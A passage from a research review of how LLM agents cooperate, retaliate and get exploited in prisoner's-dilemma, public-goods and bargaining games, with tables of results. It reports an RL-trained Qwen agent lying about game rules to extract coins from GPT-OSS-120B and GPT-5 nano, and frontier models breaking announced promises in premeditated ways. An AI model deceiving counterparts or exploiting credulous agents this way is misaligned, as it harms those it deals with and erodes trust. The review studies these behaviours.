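Always-defect earns 5 when the model cooperates and 1 when it doesn't, so if the model cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, always-defect averages 1 + 4x and the model averages 1 − x. For Claude 3 Haiku, a is 0.626 and b is 0.397, so x is 0.397/0.771, or about 51%. The next table gives the results for all three models, with the fingerprint in the same order as before.

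| Model | Fingerprint | Cooperation with always-defect | Always-defect earns | Model earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987, 0.626, 0.647, 0.397 | 51% | 3.06 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.996, 0.473, 0.323, 0.163 | 24% | 1.94 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992, 0.091, 0.159, 0.151 | 14% | 1.57 | 0.86 |

An opponent that always defects would earn slightly more per round against Claude 3 Haiku than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation, while Claude 3 Haiku would earn about half a point. This is exploitation in the strict sense, though the opponent's gain is small and far less than the agent's loss. In the long run, an opponent could earn at most about 3.09 points per round from an agent with this fingerprint, by cooperating only after rounds in which both players defected.

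GPT-4o-mini would also lose points to always-defect, but a selfish opponent would do much better by cooperating with it. Once GPT-4o-mini has retaliated, it returns to cooperation only 32% of the time, even if the opponent has just cooperated. A single betrayal can therefore lead to a long stretch of lost cooperation, which deters cheating even though the model cooperates 47% of the time after being cheated. That rate is above the safe limit on forgiveness of one third, but the limit assumes an agent that resumes cooperation as soon as its opponent does.

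The 5 points a defector earns in the first round raise its average more when the match has a limited length. If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round and the model cooperates first, always-defect would average about 3.30 points per round against Claude 3 Haiku and 2.37 against GPT-4o-mini.

All of these figures rest on fingerprints that pool every opponent the model met. Few opponents in the last tournament defected persistently, so the probabilities mostly describe reactions to occasional defections, and a model might cooperate less after the tenth in a row. GPT-4o-mini's probabilities depended heavily on its opponents. In the earlier 10% run, which had many more classic programs, its probabilities of cooperating after being cheated and after mutual defection were 0.155 and 0.089. Those would give always-defect only about 1.38 points a round, well below 1.94. The models are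 also old, so the calculation shows how to read a fingerprint, but its results shouldn't be carried over to current systems.

Claude 3 Haiku nevertheless grew from four copies to five in this tournament, while the less forgiving GPT-4o-mini fell to three. No persistent defector was present to exploit Claude 3 Haiku. The random player had one copy left after the first phase and none two phases later. Among agents that mostly cooperate, being ready to resume cooperation does little harm and can end a run of retaliation sooner.

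OpenAI's models may forgive defections partly because they sometimes don't consider the opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label a 10% sample of the players' rationales, partly for whether the writer had considered the opponent's likely strategy. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when they had considered it, and never in the 23 or so cases when they hadn't. Gemini retaliated 97% of the time when it had considered it and 85% when it hadn't. In one rationale, an OpenAI model praised the mutual trust in the match and said both sides had always cooperated, though its opponent, the random player, had defected in the previous round.

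Some of what looks like forgiveness may therefore be inattention, as it probably was when Llama 2 went back to cooperating with a long history in its prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales cause the moves. The correlation is consistent with that, but it would also appear if models already inclined to cooperate wrote less about their opponents.

### Models that write whole strategies

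In all these matches, the model chose one move at a time, so a model that misread the history could seem kind. Willis and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in plain English, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 strategies each from aggressive, cooperative and neutral instructions. The neutral strategies played almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Most of both opened by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning towards human values may explain why neutral instructions produced cooperation.

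They then used a Moran process to test which attitude would spread. The population has 12 players, each with one attitude. Every player plays every other for 1,000 rounds, drawing a strategy at random for each match from the 25 written for its attitude. The process then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left. If scores made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which is 33% for four players out of 12 and 67% for eight, so a departure from those figures indicates selection.

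GPT-4o's aggressive strategies outscored its cooperative ones, on average, when the two met, but aggression took over the population in only 14 of 100 runs. With four players of each attitude, an aggressive player averages about 2.08 over all its matches, while a cooperative player averages 2.47, because the cooperative and neutral players earn about 3 from one another.

If eight of the 12 players are aggressive, a cooperative player meets too few cooperative partners to make up its losses, and both types of player earn about 1.94 on average. Aggression took over in 66% of these runs, almost exactly its starting share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies took over in only 36% of runs with the same starting majority. They were worse at aggression and earned 1.42, compared with 1.41 for cooperative strategies.

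Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs for each condition. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) later did the same with four models from Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In the balanced population, with prompts that described the game openly, aggression took over in at most 14% of runs for each of the eight models.

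The cooperative strategies also mostly scored about as well as the aggressive ones in direct matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies earned 1.890 points a round against its aggressive ones, which earned 1.893. Two players' scores differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, which creates a 5-point gap. Over 1,000 rounds, the aggressors therefore gained less than one net unanswered defection per match, and tit-for-tat would do about as well against them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the main exception among the newer models. Its cooperators earned 1.651 and its aggressors 2.102, a difference of about 90 net unanswered defections per match.

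### When a story disguises the game

All three studies also used a prompt that hides the game. It presents one of four stories with the same incentives, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, and avoids the language of game theory. The model writes a general plan for the story, and only then learns the rules of the game and adapts the plan to them. (One of the original stories had academic researchers choosing whether to share findings or hide them from a colleague. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so Willis and colleagues replaced it with one about commercial engineering.)

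The table compares the open and disguised prompts for all ten models. Scores are points per round in matches between a model's own cooperative and aggressive strategies. The takeover columns give the share of runs starting with eight aggressive players out of 12 that ended with only aggressive players.

| Model | Open: cooperator / aggressor | Disguised: cooperator / aggressor | Open: aggressive takeover | Disguised: aggressive takeover |
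|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.55 / 2.09 | 2.08 / 2.29 | 66% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.41 / 1.42 | 2.02 / 2.24 | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89 / 1.89 | 1.51 / 1.92 | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 / 1.24 | 0.99 / 1.80 | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40 / 2.40 | 1.70 / 1.97 | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.07 / 1.08 | 2.39 / 2.40 | 22% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.65 / 2.10 | 1.41 / 2.16 | 37% | 48% |
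| Qwen3-Max | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.85 / 2.09 | 19% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.88 / 1.88 | 1.37 / 2.29 | 17% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.76 / 1.84 | 1.17 / 2.12 | 45% | 70% |

For eight of the ten models, the disguise widened the gap between aggressor and cooperator. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies had scored level with the aggressive ones, but under the disguise they earned 1.507 points a round against 1.917, a gap of about 82 unanswered defections per match. For GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, the gap was more than 180 defections. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies earned slightly less than 1 point a round, which any player can guarantee itself by always defecting. The two exceptions were OpenAI models. GPT-4o's gap narrowed, and GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies lost nothing under either prompt.

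The game and its payoffs were the same under both prompts, so the cooperative strategies must have responded differently to defection. None of the three studies reports which rules allowed aggressive strategies to exploit them. Strategies written for a trading partner might well give a warning or a second chance before retaliating, which would leave them open to exploitation, but this is a guess. The scores are also averages over 25 strategies on each side, so a few very lenient ones may account for much of the loss.

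Even under the disguise, every model's aggressive strategies earned less from the cooperative ones than the cooperative ones earned from each other (2.57 to 3.00 points). So by the strict definition, the aggressors harmed the cooperators without exploiting them. One reason is that the models wrote the aggressive strategies without seeing the strategies they would face. An opponent that had studied a particular lenient strategy could time its defections to take advantage of that strategy.

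Aggression can spread in these populations without being the most profitable way to play. Once aggressors are the majority, most matches are against an aggressor, so each attitude's success depends mostly on how it does in those matches. Under the disguise, GLM-5.1's aggressive strategies earned 1.54 against each other, while its cooperative ones earned 1.17 against them. Aggression took over in 70% of those runs, slightly more than its starting share.

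GPT-5.4 Mini's takeover rate doubled for another reason. Its aggressive strategies became milder, and their earnings against each other rose from 1.02 to 1.98. An aggressive takeover there is less harmful than under the open prompt, where two aggressors earn barely more than they would from mutual defection. The same thing happened when the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies then averaged 2.43 against each other and took over in 59% of runs from the eight-player majority.

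Mistakes also helped the aggressors. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, the share of balanced runs that ended in aggression rose for every model and prompt in both of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies. One cause, according to the 2025 study, is that an occasional deliberate defection can pass for an accident. Another is that cooperators earn less from each other. Under the open prompt, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 points without errors and 2.07 with them, which left them much less to offset their losses to aggressors.

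In the May study, each model turned its own strategies into code, so a model's weak result might reflect poor programming. *Not a Monolith* had GPT-5.4 Mini convert all the strategies, then had a DeepSeek model convert a random tenth of them again. The share of runs ending in aggression changed by 4 percentage points at most. The split between cooperative and neutral endings was much less stable, and the more common of the two changed in five of 12 cases. This instability matters little because the two attitudes play so similarly.

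### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can't retaliate against the player that cheated it, because players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated in the last round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three such games. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under collective instructions, with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and 512 under selfish instructions, with words such as "self-interested" and "opportunistic".

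Each game lasts 20 rounds. In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and a player that doesn't contribute keeps 1 more unit. In the third game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows if they take little and collapses if they take too much.

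Each of 512 simulated users picks a model and a kind of instruction. In every generation, each user's agent plays four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compares its score with one other user's and may copy that user's choice, with a probability that rises with the difference in scores. Occasionally, a choice changes at random. After 2,000 generations, the researchers recorded how many users still gave collective instructions and measured the population's welfare on a scale where 0% is the lowest total score the game allows and 100% is the highest.

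| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The collective-risk game's welfare score of 23% is no better than the other two results, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24% on this scale. A group can score below 24% because the lowest total comes when contributions fall one short of the target. In groups of four, cooperation held up reasonably well in two of the games.

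The collective-risk game shows how over-cooperation can encourage free-riding. Players using collective strategies tend to keep contributing after the group has enough contributors. A player that contributes nothing then gets 3 units a round while contributors get 2, and at first this harms no one. Other users copy the higher-scoring strategy until too few players contribute for the group to meet its target.

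These results look very different from the Moran studies, where cooperative strategies usually resisted the aggressive ones. Population size alone can't explain the difference, because the population had 512 users whether the groups were small or large. The number of players in each game also matters, and it did change.

Tit-for-tat has no good equivalent in a large group, because punishing a free-rider also hurts the other cooperators. The temptation to free-ride grows with the size of the group. In the public goods game, a player gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their high scores encourage others to copy them. If half the users gave collective instructions, about one in 16 groups of four would be all cooperators, but practically no groups of 64 would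 be.

The instructions also differ. An aggressive strategy may sacrifice points to hurt an opponent, and the aggressive strategies in the prisoner's dilemma often did worse than cooperative ones against every kind of opponent. A selfish agent is told only to get a good result for itself, which is closer to what a user would want from a delegate. Users also copied one another by comparing scores, whereas the Moran process copies players in proportion to their total score. When the researchers made users more responsive to differences in score, the share of collective users generally fell. Letting each agent play 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference.

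Zúñiga Bolívar noted that the May results disagree with this line of work, and left open whether the copying rule or the scale explains the difference. Running the prisoner's dilemma strategies under the score-comparison rule, or the group games under a Moran process, would help to separate the two explanations. The group study also leaves out communication between agents, recognition of previous free-riders, switching costs and brand loyalty, all of which might protect cooperators.

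## Can an opponent learn to exploit a model, or talk it into a bad deal?

The opponents described so far followed fixed rules or played strategies that a model had written before seeing the other side. They could not practise against a particular target, and in most of the games they could not talk to it. A real counterpart may be able to do both. A firm that deals every day with agents built on the same chat model can try many approaches, keep the ones that work, and make whatever claims help it get a better deal.

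### Trust-and-Split, a game that depends on talk

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called Trust-and-Split to study this. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each round, each player gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Neither can see the other's hand, so they have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Each sends one message per round, and they alternate who goes first.

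Both players then state at the same time how many coins they want. If the requests add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The game then reveals both hands and requests before the next round, which exposes any lie about a hand.

The two players do best together if they report their hands truthfully and let whoever has the winning hand take all ten coins. That player earns 100 points and the other earns nothing, and since each holds the winning hand half the time, both average 50 points a round. But within a single round, asking for all ten coins never earns a player less than asking for fewer. If both ask for all ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The next table gives the averages for these two ways of playing and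 two others.

| How A and B play | A earns per round | B earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth and leave the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
| A tells the truth but always asks for all ten; B still leaves the coins to the winning hand | 52.5 | 25 |
| A always claims the winning hand and asks for all ten; B believes it | 55 | 0 |
| Both always ask for all ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |

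Cheating hurts the victim much more than it helps the cheater. Player A gains 2.5 points by grabbing coins from an honest partner, who loses 25. If A also lies, it gains another 2.5 and the partner loses its last 25.

### Greed from ordinary training

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its higher-scoring games. Piche and colleagues compared each game's score with the scores of other games that had the same random deal, so that lucky hands didn't count as good play. They trained open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against copies of themselves, and rewarded each copy only for its own score. Besides Trust-and-Split, the models played the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves relabelled A and B, and a bargaining game without messages.

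In all three games, every model ended up with the scores that greedy play produces. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started above that level and gradually fell to it. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models scored higher for a while before their scores dropped sharply, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and moved directly to greedy play. Selfish players who know which round is last have reason to defect in every round, but the researchers found no difference when they made match lengths random.

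In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents reported their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins anyway. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner would have asked for all ten whatever they said.

The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' scores, which produced cooperators that averaged 49.9 points each with one another. Against the greedy agents, the cooperators earned 17.5 points and the greedy agents earned 50.6. This barely counts as exploitation, because the greedy agents scored only 0.7 points more than cooperators do among themselves, but the cooperators lost about two thirds of their usual score.

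Each agent learned to improve its own results while its partner did the same, and neither was trained to cheat. Roughly the same thing would happen if two firms each tuned a purchasing agent on its own profits. The experiments used small models and two-player games, but several model families shifted away from cooperation in the same way, which suggests that a model's initial tendency to cooperate does little to prevent that shift under this kind of training.

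### Training an agent against one fixed model

A fixed model is an easier target because a strategy that works against it will keep working. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to maximise its own score in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that did not learn during the experiment. GPT-OSS-120B was set to low reasoning effort, so it wrote only a little working before each answer. Averaged over three runs, Qwen did badly at first, began to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps, and then kept widening the gap.

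They repeated the test against GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, also at low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent began to win after about 150 steps. They ran this version only once because of the cost. It took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and about $300 in GPT-5 nano fees, so almost any company could afford a search like this.

The sample conversations show how the Qwen agent sometimes won. In one kind of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the Qwen agent held scissors. The Qwen agent claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this without questioning the claim, and its short reasoning covered only the arithmetic of the split. GPT-5 nano accepted the same kind of false ranking.

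The lie suits the game because revealing the hands at the end of the round doesn't expose it. A player who misreported its hand would be caught then, but this agent reported its hand correctly and lied about the ranking, a rule that everyone already knows. The victim could have caught the lie by checking the ranking or by noticing how few points it was earning.

This is credulity, since the model acted on a false statement that it had the means to reject. It isn't good evidence of generosity, because leaving the coins to whoever values them more is the cooperative plan in this game, and a selfish player who expected to get its turn later would follow it too. A test for generosity would correct the ranking and check whether the model still gave up its coins. Forgiveness may have played a part, because the model kept dealing with a partner that had taken more than its share in earlier rounds,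 but the model may never have noticed the imbalance.

The result also doesn't show how much of the gap came from lying. A greedy agent that sent only truthful messages would still open a gap of 27.5 points against an honest cooperator, as the table shows. The experiment did not test OpenAI's strongest models, or these two models with longer reasoning, which might be enough for them to recall that rock beats scissors. The paper proposes a training method called Advantage Alignment as a remedy, and an agent trained to exploit the resulting models learned to cooperate with them instead.

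If each training step covered 64 games, as the batch size suggests, the exploiter needed around 3,000 games of practice to pull ahead of GPT-OSS-120B and nearly 10,000 to pull ahead of GPT-5 nano. A stranger who meets an agent once can't practise like this, but many users' agents may run on the same model, and an attacker can practise in private on a copy before meeting any of them.

### Steering an opponent that is still learning

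Training an opponent against a fixed model finds weaknesses the model already has. If the model also learns from its games, the opponent may be able to create new ones. In opponent shaping, a player chooses moves partly for their effect on what the other player will learn. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each copy chose its move by writing a single letter.

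One copy, an ordinary learner, sees the previous round and updates itself after every 20 rounds to improve its own score. The other copy, the shaper, also sees a running count of how often each outcome has occurred. It updates itself only after 100 rounds, by which time the learner has updated five times. The shaper's reward is its total score over all 100 rounds, so it gains from early moves that make the learner easier to cheat later.

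In a prisoner's dilemma that paid a lone defector 4 points instead of 5, with the other payoffs standard, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 point each per round. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The players' scores differ by 4 points when only one defects and are equal otherwise, so an average gap of 3.86 means that the shaper defected while the learner cooperated in at least 96% of rounds.

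The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply and held its cooperation at a level that kept the learner cooperating, before slowly withdrawing most of what remained. Learners that started out less willing to cooperate needed longer encouragement, but the shaper scored between 3.95 and 3.99 whether the learner's initial chance of cooperating was about 75%, 50% or 25%. When one ordinary learner was given a running count of outcomes without the longer training horizon, both players still earned 1.00.

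The learner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, but training left it with a strategy that earned a tenth of that. One likely reason is that it had almost stopped defecting, so it had little chance to learn how much better defection would score. Its loss therefore reflects a weakness in how it learned, and doesn't show that a model of this size is naturally forgiving or generous.

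The shaper's advantage depends on the learner changing in response to play. A shaper wouldn't have this advantage over a chat model whose weights stay fixed during a match, but it could have it over an agent whose owner regularly retrains it on records of past negotiations. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one very small model, without messages. They also showed that shaping can help the learner. When the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation, it led the learner to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86 points a round instead of 1.

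### Planned lies and changed minds

The Qwen agent learned to lie by training against one victim. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for lies by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, none of which had been trained to lie. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game, and the researchers repeated each set-up 20 times.

In each round, every agent first writes a private plan that includes its intended action. The agents then announce their intended actions in turn, so later speakers see what earlier ones said. Finally, each agent chooses its real action in private. Afterwards, the agents see what everyone did and rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings appear in the next round's planning prompt.

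An agent breaks a promise when its action differs from its announcement. Shi and colleagues count the broken promise as premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement. If the plan matched the announcement, the agent announced honestly and then changed its mind, perhaps because of what the others had said.

The six games are about shared interests. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In El Farol, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the group goes. In a fishing game, people share a lake whose fish stock collapses if they catch too much. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, somebody must give up a small reward or everyone who held back loses heavily. The last two are a public goods game and Weakest Link, where everybody's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. The table gives the share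 of turns in which an agent broke its promise when all five agents were the same model. Planned breaks are before the slash and unplanned ones after it.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.6% / 0.1% | 26.2% / 0.5% | 98.2% / 0.2% |
| El Farol | 15.9% / 33.4% | 27.0% / 9.6% | 98.6% / 0.0% |
| Shared lake | 40.2% / 34.0% | 48.0% / 5.8% | 2.8% / 7.3% |
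| Volunteer's Dilemma | 1.3% / 27.9% | 27.5% / 34.4% | 57.2% / 8.5% |
| Public goods | 23.5% / 2.0% | 18.2% / 1.6% | 82.9% / 4.7% |
| Weakest Link | 11.6% / 3.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 18.8% / 6.2% |

Most broken promises were planned, but no model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in Weakest Link, where all five agents chose the highest effort, but broke more than 60% of its promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's broken promises in that game were changes of mind, and they became more common as the rounds went on.

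Models sometimes lied less when lying didn't benefit them. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round and only 6% in the second, although the rate later rose to between 12% and 28%. Over the ten rounds of the public goods game, the share of promises GPT-5.2 broke fell from 97% to 5%, but in the Diner's Dilemma it broke at least 90% throughout.

These rates depend on what the models wrote in their plans, which may not be what produced their moves. The planning prompt may also have suggested that an agent's words and actions could differ, because it had separate questions about each and instructed the agent to maximise its own outcome. Shi and colleagues caution against treating the figures as estimates for deployed systems.

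### Who lost by it

The number of broken promises is a poor measure of the harm done. In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive dish always earns a player 3.8 points more than ordering the cheap one, but lowers each of the other four players' scores by 1.2. Everyone earns 3 if all five order cheap and 2 if all five order expensive. A group of GPT-5.2 agents broke almost every promise and earned 2.00 each. A group of Llama agents broke promises just as often but earned 2.99 each, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

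A single Llama agent earned much less than the GPT-5.2 or Claude agents it was grouped with. Announcing first, it averaged 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. These averages are consistent with the other four always ordering the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. When it announced last, after hearing all the others, its average fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude. A single Claude agent among GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00, the same as the others. Both models announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one in the first round, and by the fourth they were announcing the expensive dish.

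Lone agents in groups of Llama agents gained the most. A GPT-5.2 agent that announced last among four Llama agents averaged 6.31 points, while the Llama agents averaged 1.82 each. A Claude agent that announced first averaged 5.99, and the Llama agents 1.95. Both lone agents earned about twice the 3 points they would have earned under full cooperation, and the Llama agents earned over a third less than they do among themselves, which meets the strict definition of exploitation. The GPT-5.2 and Claude majorities that took advantage of a single Llama agent don't quite meet it, because they earned less than 3 points.

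Shi and colleagues think that Llama 4 Maverick treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. If so, the Llama agents lost because they were too trusting. The paper's own data fit this account poorly. In the all-Llama groups, nearly every agent announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so a belief that the others would order cheaply doesn't explain their choice. They also gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5. In the group with four GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent's order matched another agent's announcement 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

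Generosity would explain the orders about as well, and so would a habit of choosing whatever dish keeps the bill low. The results for larger minorities complicate the explanation further, since two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents scored 4.38 points to the GPT-5.2 agents' 1.53.

A big payoff gap doesn't always mean that the lower-scoring agents lost anything. In El Farol, one Claude agent averaged 8.55 points among four Llama agents that earned almost nothing. (The paper's text puts the gaps in this game below 0.40, but its own table contradicts this.) Llama agents also earned almost nothing in all-Llama groups, because they nearly always stayed at home, so the Claude agent was going to a bar they had left empty. Similarly, at the lake, a lone Claude agent took 3.58 fish a round by catching fish that its four Llama neighbours were leaving behind. They took 2.08 each, about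 the same as they did without it.

### How the gains compare with always-defect

The simplest exploiter always defects. Its equivalents in these games are the player who always asks for ten coins and the diner who always orders the expensive dish. The next table compares what such players earn with what the trained and talking opponents earned. The first two rows repeat earlier calculations, and the fifth follows from the payoffs.

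| Opponent and victim | Opponent earns | Each earns if all cooperate | Victim earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect against always-cooperate, standard payoffs | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Always-defect against Claude 3 Haiku's fingerprint | 3.06 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Shaper against learner, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3.96 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Greedy agent against trained cooperator, Trust-and-Split | 50.6 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
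| Always-expensive against four who always order cheap | 6.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2, announcing last, against four Llama agents | 6.31 | 3 | 1.82 |

An opponent needs no skill to exploit an agent that never retaliates. The GPT-5.2 agent among the Llamas got 93% of what a diner who always orders the expensive meal would get from four committed cooperators, so its announcements can't have added much. Practice and lying become useful against agents that defend themselves. Always-defect would earn 1 point a round from tit-for-tat. It would also end up with about 1 point against the learner in the shaping experiment, because defecting is the better reply to a constant defector and ordinary training would move the learner toward it. The shaper got nearly four times as much from the same kind of learner by cooperating first.

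The best possible opponent against Claude 3 Haiku's fingerprint would do barely better than one that always defects. But a fingerprint covers only moves, not false claims about the rules. The Qwen agent used such a claim to get coins from a model that would otherwise have had good reason to ask for them.

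## Does preference training cause the generosity, and do newer models still show it?

Developers train a base model only to continue text. To turn it into a chat model, they usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from examples of good answers, and then preference training, in which it learns from human or AI judgments of which answers are better. People tend to approve of agreeable, accommodating answers, so one explanation for lenient play is that preference training rewards these habits and they carry over into games as cooperation and forgiveness.

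To test whether preference training causes the generosity, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training in the same game. Ideally, some opponents would defect, because a model that cooperates with a copy of itself may be neither generous nor forgiving. Tit-for-tat also cooperates with a copy of itself.

### The same model before and after tuning

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) came closest to this test in *Coopshift*. They used seven open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each with a public base version, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a later version. In six of the models, the later version comes from preference training. The seventh, DeepSeekMath, is a mathematics model whose last stage was reinforcement learning of another kind.

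Copies of one version played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt included the payoffs, the goal of maximising long-run points, the 99% chance of another round and up to 40 past rounds. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves by the base version, the version tuned on examples and the final version, averaged over all the payoffs tested. It covers two of the seven games, the public goods game and a three-player donation game.

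| Model | Public goods: base / examples / final | Donation: base / examples / final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 10 / 7 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100 / 38 / 36 | 100 / 10 / 5 |
| Mistral 7B (tuned as Zephyr) | 48 / 54 / 89 | 48 / 27 / 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned as Tülu 3) | 98 / 38 / 30 | 89 / 14 / 6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 37 / 39 / 46 | 42 / 31 / 35 |
| Qwen3 8B (tuned as Nemotron-Cascade) | 16 / 53 / 41 | 1 / 4 / 3 |
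| DeepSeekMath 7B | 99 / 36 / 4 | 96 / 9 / 4 |

If preference training caused the cooperation, the final version of a model would cooperate clearly more than the version tuned on examples. In the public goods game, the final version cooperated clearly more in three models and less in four. Contributions rose by about 4 points on average across the six preference-trained models, but fell slightly when Zephyr was excluded. Zephyr's contributions rose by 35 points in that game while its donations fell by 12, so it didn't become more generous in general.

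The larger change came with supervised fine-tuning, which cut average cooperation in the donation game from 54% to 14%. The base models' cooperation is hard to interpret as generosity, because most of them cooperated at about the same rate whatever the payoffs were. Llama's base version contributed 98% of the time in the public goods game whether contributing cost a little or a lot. After fine-tuning on examples, it contributed 51% of the time at the lowest cost and 26% at the highest. SmolLM2's base version almost always cooperated in the public goods and donation games. But in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each claim a sum and the lower claimant gets a bonus, it claimed close to the minimum, which is the least cooperative choice. A model that favoured whichever option came first could produce that pattern, although nobody has tested this. Tuning seems to have made the models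 respond to the incentives, and that may explain much of the fall in cooperation.

Preference training may still make a model more willing to open with cooperation. In one-round games run by Liu and colleagues, the final versions contributed to the public good 8.6 points more often than the versions tuned on examples. In the other five two-option games, the difference ranged from −3.9 to +3.5 points and varied widely between models. The difference in the public goods game disappeared when copies of a model played each other repeatedly.

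Each version played only against itself, so some of the fall in repeated play could come from the partners' behavior. To remove that effect, the researchers gave both tuned versions the same saved records of earlier public goods games and asked for the next move. When the prompt said the game would probably continue, the two contributed almost equally often (42% and 41%). With the records hidden, the final version contributed about 5 percentage points more often. These results are consistent with a friendlier opening move, but they don't show greater tolerance once the model has seen how others behave.

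Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two also lowered cooperation, by about 1 point in the base versions, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points in the final versions, averaged over six games. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a defection, one copy of a model may stop cooperating, its partner may do the same, and neither then resumes. If so, these models forgive too little, whereas Llama 2 went back to cooperating with an opponent that kept defecting.

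The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from testing Nemotron-Cascade at successive stages of its later training. In single decisions across five games, it cooperated 40% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 56% after preference training and 67% after a further stage that rewarded following instructions. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code left the figure between 61% and 66%. In repeated play, the instruction-following stage raised cooperation from 39% to 53%, and the model almost stopped responding to the payoffs. A model would behave this way if training had made it agreeable regardless of its own payoff. But this is one model, and the stage with the clearest effect rewarded following explicit instructions, not pleasing a rater.

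Liu and colleagues' results weigh against a simple causal explanation of cooperation, but all seven models are small. The results also provide almost no evidence about forgiveness, because none of the models faced a persistent defector in these matches.

### Imitation and the wording of the game

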